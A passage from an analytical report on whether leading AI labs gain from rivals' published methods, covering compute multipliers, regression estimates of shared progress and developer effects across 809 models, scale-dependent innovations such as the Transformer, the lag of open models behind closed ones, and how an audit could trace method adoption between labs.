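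If a lab finds private methods worth 4x a year and each stays private for 4.4 months, it holds a lead of about 1.7x. If each stays private for 20 months, the lead is about 10x. Both figures are too high because they assume that rivals never find anything the leader lacks. But the comparison shows why it matters whether even one capable lab publishes what it finds, including a lab that isn't the best and doesn't know it has found another lab's secret.

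Rediscovery could be slower than in this example for a few reasons. Some methods show their value only in very large training runs, which a follower may not be able to afford. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023, before most of the papers in this report came out, that leading labs were increasingly keeping new algorithms to themselves, and that these spread only through leaks or parallel discovery. They added that staff who changed jobs carried much of the knowledge. A lab that paid its researchers enough to stay would lose fewer secrets that way.

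Rivals can move fast once they know what to look for. Epoch AI reports an unconfirmed rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. OpenAI had probably had the method for some time before announcing it.

### Models that stay inside the lab

OpenAI had to announce o1 to sell it, and the announcement showed every rival that the approach worked. A lab that kept its best model to itself would withhold both that evidence and the outputs that followers need for distillation. Epoch AI notes that leaders could limit distillation by reserving their strongest models for internal use or for chosen customers. In the example, a follower that had relied on a *D* of 3 would then see the gap grow from 6.7x back to 20x, even if no lab had discovered anything new.

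The follower would lose this help gradually, since it could still learn from the older models the leader had sold. Those models would help less as the leader's internal model got further ahead of them.

Outsiders can't easily see how large this difference is. Amodei wrote that AI companies use their extra chips partly to develop new ideas and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready for release. He also denied a rumour that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the help of a larger model. Meta did train Llama 4 Maverick this way.

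But withholding a model costs money. Customers fund much of the leaders' work, and a lab that sells nothing new gives its rivals time to win those customers. A leader could avoid this loss by selling a smaller model trained on the large one's outputs. Customers may not object much, since Epoch AI says that human judges preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Rivals could then train only on the outputs of the smaller model, which scores noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge.

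### AI systems that speed up their owner's research

An AI system that helps its owner do research could matter more than any single method, because it would raise the rate at which the lab finds new ones. Suppose that two labs have equal chips and each finds methods worth 4x a year. If a better AI system makes research at one lab 25% faster, its methods multiply to

$$4^{1.25} \approx 5.7$$

a year, and with no sharing its lead grows by about 1.4x annually. If research there is twice as fast, the lab gains 16x a year and its lead quadruples annually.

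Sharing limits this kind of lead but doesn't remove it. Even if each method becomes public after 4.4 months, the lab that works twice as fast holds private methods worth 2.8x at any time, compared with 1.7x at the normal speed. The lead could also reinforce itself, because some of the new methods would improve the AI system that does the research. Yudkowsky added this recursivity to Hanson's list, and Amodei thought it might make a temporary lead durable.

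Pilz and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2023, noting that the largest spenders could afford to run the most automated researchers. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that these gains were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. It thought the leaders could then pull further ahead in ability even if the compute gap stayed the same.

The effect may be smaller than in the example, for two main reasons. Research needs experiments as well as ideas and code, and an AI system that writes code faster doesn't supply more chips to run the experiments. Leaders also sell access to their models, so their rivals' researchers can use them too. The advantage then depends on the gap between a lab's internal system and the best one its rivals can buy or download, and on how many copies each lab can run. A leader that withheld its best model from sale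 would widen that gap.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares what would happen if AI improved only its own software with what would happen if it also improved chips and factories. In the software case, Forethought expects power to be strongly concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also depended on chip-making and industry, power would be spread across more countries, because no AI lab owns the whole supply chain. In the software case, followers' papers would do little to spread power if the leader's systems were finding methods faster than followers could publish them.

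## What the measurements show about shared and private methods

Using the gap formula requires real values for the multipliers from shared and private methods. Leaders don't publish those values, but researchers can estimate averages from the scores and sizes of many models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

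### A regression on 809 models

The researchers, who work at MIT, took each model's score on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, corrected it for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10}c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the score of model *i* as a fraction and *c<sub>i</sub>* is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which keeps rising as the score nears 100%. The period effect, *δ<sub>t</sub>*, takes one value for all models in each of three periods and represents methods that everyone has by then. The developer effect, *ν<sub>j</sub>*, is the "secret sauce", or whatever makes one company's models better than a small developer's at the same compute. The last term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

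The fit puts *β<sub>c</sub>* at 0.789, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. With equal compute, models from July 2024 to March 2025 scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from October 2022 to September 2023. Dividing one number by the other turns the improvement into a compute multiplier:

$$M = 10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

Developers could therefore match the earlier models with 7.5 times less compute, but the compute used for the best models grew by a factor of about 5,000. The table breaks down the rise in score from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

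| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect (OpenAI compared with Meta) | +0.3 |
| Unexplained | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

More compute alone would have produced a larger gain than the actual one. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they summarise the share at the frontier as 80% to 90%.

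Compute matters much less across all 809 models, where it explains 32% of the differences in scores. Developer effects explain 14% to 18%, and nearly half remains unexplained. Methods also matter more for small models. Between 2023 and the end of the study, the compute needed by the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% fell about 50-fold. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to that drop.

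The next table gives some of the developer effects as compute multipliers relative to small developers. The ranges are a rough calculation from the study's standard errors.

| Developer | Multiplier | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |
| Google | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7x | 2x to 22x |
| Anthropic | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
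| Microsoft | 60.5x | 37x to 99x |

The ranges for Anthropic and OpenAI are too wide to show whether either company uses compute better than a small developer. The study found clear evidence that some companies have an advantage of their own, but not that these two do.

### What the estimates contain

The period effect doesn't show who learned from whom. If every major lab started using the same 2x method in 2024, the effect would double whether the labs read about the method in a DeepSeek paper, learned it from a former Google employee or each found it themselves. The effect also includes gains from better data and any gains from newer models having seen the test questions in training.

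The timing of the 7.5x shared progress suggests that followers' best-known papers contributed little to it. The same calculation gives 7.8x for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, so all the measured shared progress had happened by then. DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention near the end of that period and the V3 and R1 papers after it.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on which models the researchers include:

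| Models included | Number | Shared progress by the last period |
|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.5x |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 2.2x |
| The same, smaller half | 61 | 1.7x |
| The same, larger half | 61 | 51x |

The second and third figures could easily be due to chance. The last is so large partly because the formula divides by the effect of compute, which was smaller among the larger models. The estimates range from 1.7x to 51x, so they don't settle how much the major labs share.

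A developer effect may come from secret methods, but it may also come from better data, training on a stronger model's outputs, or tuning models to this kind of test. Nvidia's effect is the largest in the study, slightly above Microsoft's. The small model that reached 15% was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, trained with 10<sup>21.4</sup> operations. That is enough for only about 100 billion training tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used for V3. But Nvidia makes Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training what is left on the larger model's outputs. The figure leaves out the computation that went into the larger model, which is most of the computation behind the result.

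The study seems to make the opposite mistake with mixtures of experts. It calculates compute as six operations per parameter per token, and gives V3 10<sup>25.8</sup> operations. That figure matches a count of all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion. Epoch AI puts V3's compute at 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 18 times lower. DeepSeek's multiplier of 2.3x is therefore probably too small, because it leaves out the saving that its mixture-of-experts design was meant to achieve.

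This mistake also affects the main finding. Leaders rarely disclose the size of their models, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for 16 models, including GPT-4.5. When they repeated the analysis without those models, V3 was the top performer of those left, and compute still contributed the most. But with the lower count for V3, compute would explain only about 0.5 points of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds from Llama 2 to V3, and better methods and data would explain most of the rest.

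GPT-4.5's compute is uncertain too. The study's figure of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out several months later. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. That is still most of the improvement, so compute is probably the largest factor at the frontier, but the figure of 80% to 90% is much less certain.

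The researchers also left out reasoning models such as o1, because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute they use to answer a question. The study therefore doesn't cover the clearest known case of a private method becoming public, which was OpenAI's reasoning method after DeepSeek published R1. Its data end in March 2025, before Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and the leaders' later models.

### Methods that are worth more in larger runs

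*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods that mattered most benefited some labs more than others, whereas a regression assigns every lab the same benefit from a shared method. The paper set out to explain an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better methods and data made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

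The researchers trained small models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model encodes position. Most changes gave a gain of less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains would give a 21.7x improvement over an LSTM, the type of network developers commonly used before the Transformer. A model with all the changes was only 7.9x better, because their benefits partly overlapped.

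Next, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. In both designs, the error above the lowest possible level falls as a power of compute:

$$L - L_{\min} = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

They measured an exponent *α* of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows how many times more compute the LSTM needs to match the Transformer:

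$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this advantage is about 77x at 2017 compute levels and, for an early Transformer, 352x at 2023 levels.

The other method whose value grew with scale was a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that model size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the first rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times as many tokens, while the second makes it 2.8 times larger and uses 3.5 times as many. By 2023, switching to the second rule was worth as much as a 3.7x increase in compute.

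| Innovation | Multiplier at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352x |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7x |
| All the other changes tested, with mixture of experts | 2.6x |
| Together | about 3,360x |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both came from Google or DeepMind, which Google owned, and both were public.

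Published methods may widen the gap between labs by helping the largest lab most. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute, the follower's error above the minimum is about 17% higher than the leader's when both train LSTMs and 24% higher when both train Transformers. A small lab may also fail to notice a method's value, because the gain looks modest in a small test. For labs with few chips, this limits the significance of Barnett's finding that inventing methods takes little compute.

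The largest multipliers are extrapolated from experiments at around 10<sup>17</sup> operations to 10<sup>22</sup>, and the biggest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total from 3,360x to anywhere between 485x and 35,860x. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about 20% of all gains, while Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 72%. But the finding that a few methods account for most of the progress holds across the range they tested.

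The study covers nothing after 2023, so it doesn't show whether the followers' recent methods become more valuable with scale. Both studies count operations, and neither 8-bit training nor multi-head latent attention reduces that count, so these two well-known DeepSeek contributions would barely affect either study's results even if every leader had adopted them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

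The gap between open and closed models is a simpler measure. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI then compares the best open models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models trailed by three months on average, or about 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a lag of four months and 8 points since January 2026, so the gap had widened slightly by late May.

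Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. This five-month lag is uncertain, because Epoch AI gives K2.6 a likely range of 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score is 150, it only matched GPT-5, which was more than eight months old by then.

Other comparisons produce longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Open-weight models*, also from Epoch AI, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor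 of two. If the same applied to the ECI, a four-month lag would become seven or eight months.

Labs with similar benchmark scores can also differ greatly in compute. Earlier in 2026, according to Osmonbekov, a Stanford report put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's. Fogelson and colleagues proved that scores with an upper limit converge in the long run even when one lab's spending lead keeps growing. Measuring the lag in months avoids part of this problem, because it shows how long the follower takes to reach the same score.

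All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A leader's unreleased model would make the real gap larger.

### How often the lead changed hands

If private methods were building up inside one lab, that lab should stay ahead for longer and longer. The scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 show which lab held the top position on the ECI from the release of GPT-5 onwards.

| Date | New top model | Developer | Score | Margin over the previous best |
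|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 3.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| Early February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 1.7 |
| Late February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | 1.6 |

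The lead switched between OpenAI and Google four times in under nine months. Anthropic came close in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Most of the margins are much smaller than the likely range for each score, which is about ten points wide, so a slightly different set of benchmarks might produce a different order.

The changes at the top of the index are still evidence against a large private lead among the companies' released models. They don't show that the companies used the same methods, because two labs with different but about equally valuable private methods would also take turns leading. They are also weak evidence about followers, because no Chinese model has led the index since 2023.

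### Why the lag can't show what leaders learn

A shared pool of research would produce a lag of three or four months if every lab read the same papers and the leaders simply had more chips. The same lag would also appear if the leaders learned nothing from followers and the followers copied them quickly, by working out their methods or training on their models' outputs. US agencies accuse several Chinese companies of training on leaders' outputs.

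Research that flows from followers to leaders should, if anything, make the lag longer. In the gap model, a follower that finds a 3x method catches up until the leader adopts it, then falls back to its earlier lag. The lag's increase from three months to four could therefore mean that leaders began using more of followers' research. It could also mean that leaders bought more chips or restricted access to their models, or it could be noise.

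The compute figures have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though it calls the figure for o1 speculative. Better methods could explain that difference, and so could knowing in advance that the approach worked.

### How a study could measure the flow

To measure what leaders take from followers, researchers would have to trace individual methods from one lab to another, starting with a list of published methods chosen without regard to which became popular. Barnett's 36 methods wouldn't be suitable because he chose them from those that Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 already used.

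For each method, the researchers would record the publication date. They would then search each leader's experiment logs for the dates when the leader first tested the method and first used it in a main training run, and check whether the leader had it before publication. Leaders wouldn't open these logs to rivals, but an independent auditor could read them and publish only totals, without naming any method.

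The main difficulty is independent discovery, since a leader might have found the method soon afterwards anyway. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the chance that a leader without the method starts using it in any month before publication, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance in any month afterwards. The share of later adoptions due to the paper is then roughly

$$1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading lab's chance of adopting a method is 5% a month before a follower publishes it and 20% a month afterwards. Publication would then account for about three-quarters of the adoptions that follow it, and would cut the average wait from 20 months to five. If the chance stayed at 5%, the leaders would be finding the methods without the followers' help.

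That comparison assumes that nothing else changes at the time of publication, but several labs often become able to make the same discovery at once. For instance, two groups recommended formats for 8-bit training in the same year, and Markus Rabe came up with grouped-query attention independently of Google. A new chip or an earlier paper could raise the chance of discovery everywhere and make the follower's paper look responsible.

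Delayed papers can help show whether publication leads rivals to adopt a method. Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some of its papers for six months. If rivals adopt the methods at the same rate during the delay as after it, the papers make little difference. If adoption jumps after publication, the size of the jump would measure the papers' effect. This tests what others learn from Google. DeepSeek or Moonshot could make the same test possible for their own papers by disclosing when they finished each method as well as when they published it.

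The researchers would also have to estimate how much each method helped the lab that adopted it. The auditor would need the leader's own comparison of the new method with the one it replaced, at the largest scale the leader tested.

Without access to the logs, researchers have weaker methods. Economists who study other industries have estimated that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%, according to Epoch AI. That is an average over many companies, so it may not hold for the few leading AI labs. Another technique compares the words that models overuse and arranges the models into a family tree. One such tree suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. The essay's author, Anson Ho, had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might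 have trained on text from DeepSeek's, but he wasn't sure how far to trust this kind of evidence. Even if it were reliable, it would only help trace the text a model was trained on. A leading lab could use ideas from DeepSeek's papers without any sign of it in its models' vocabulary.
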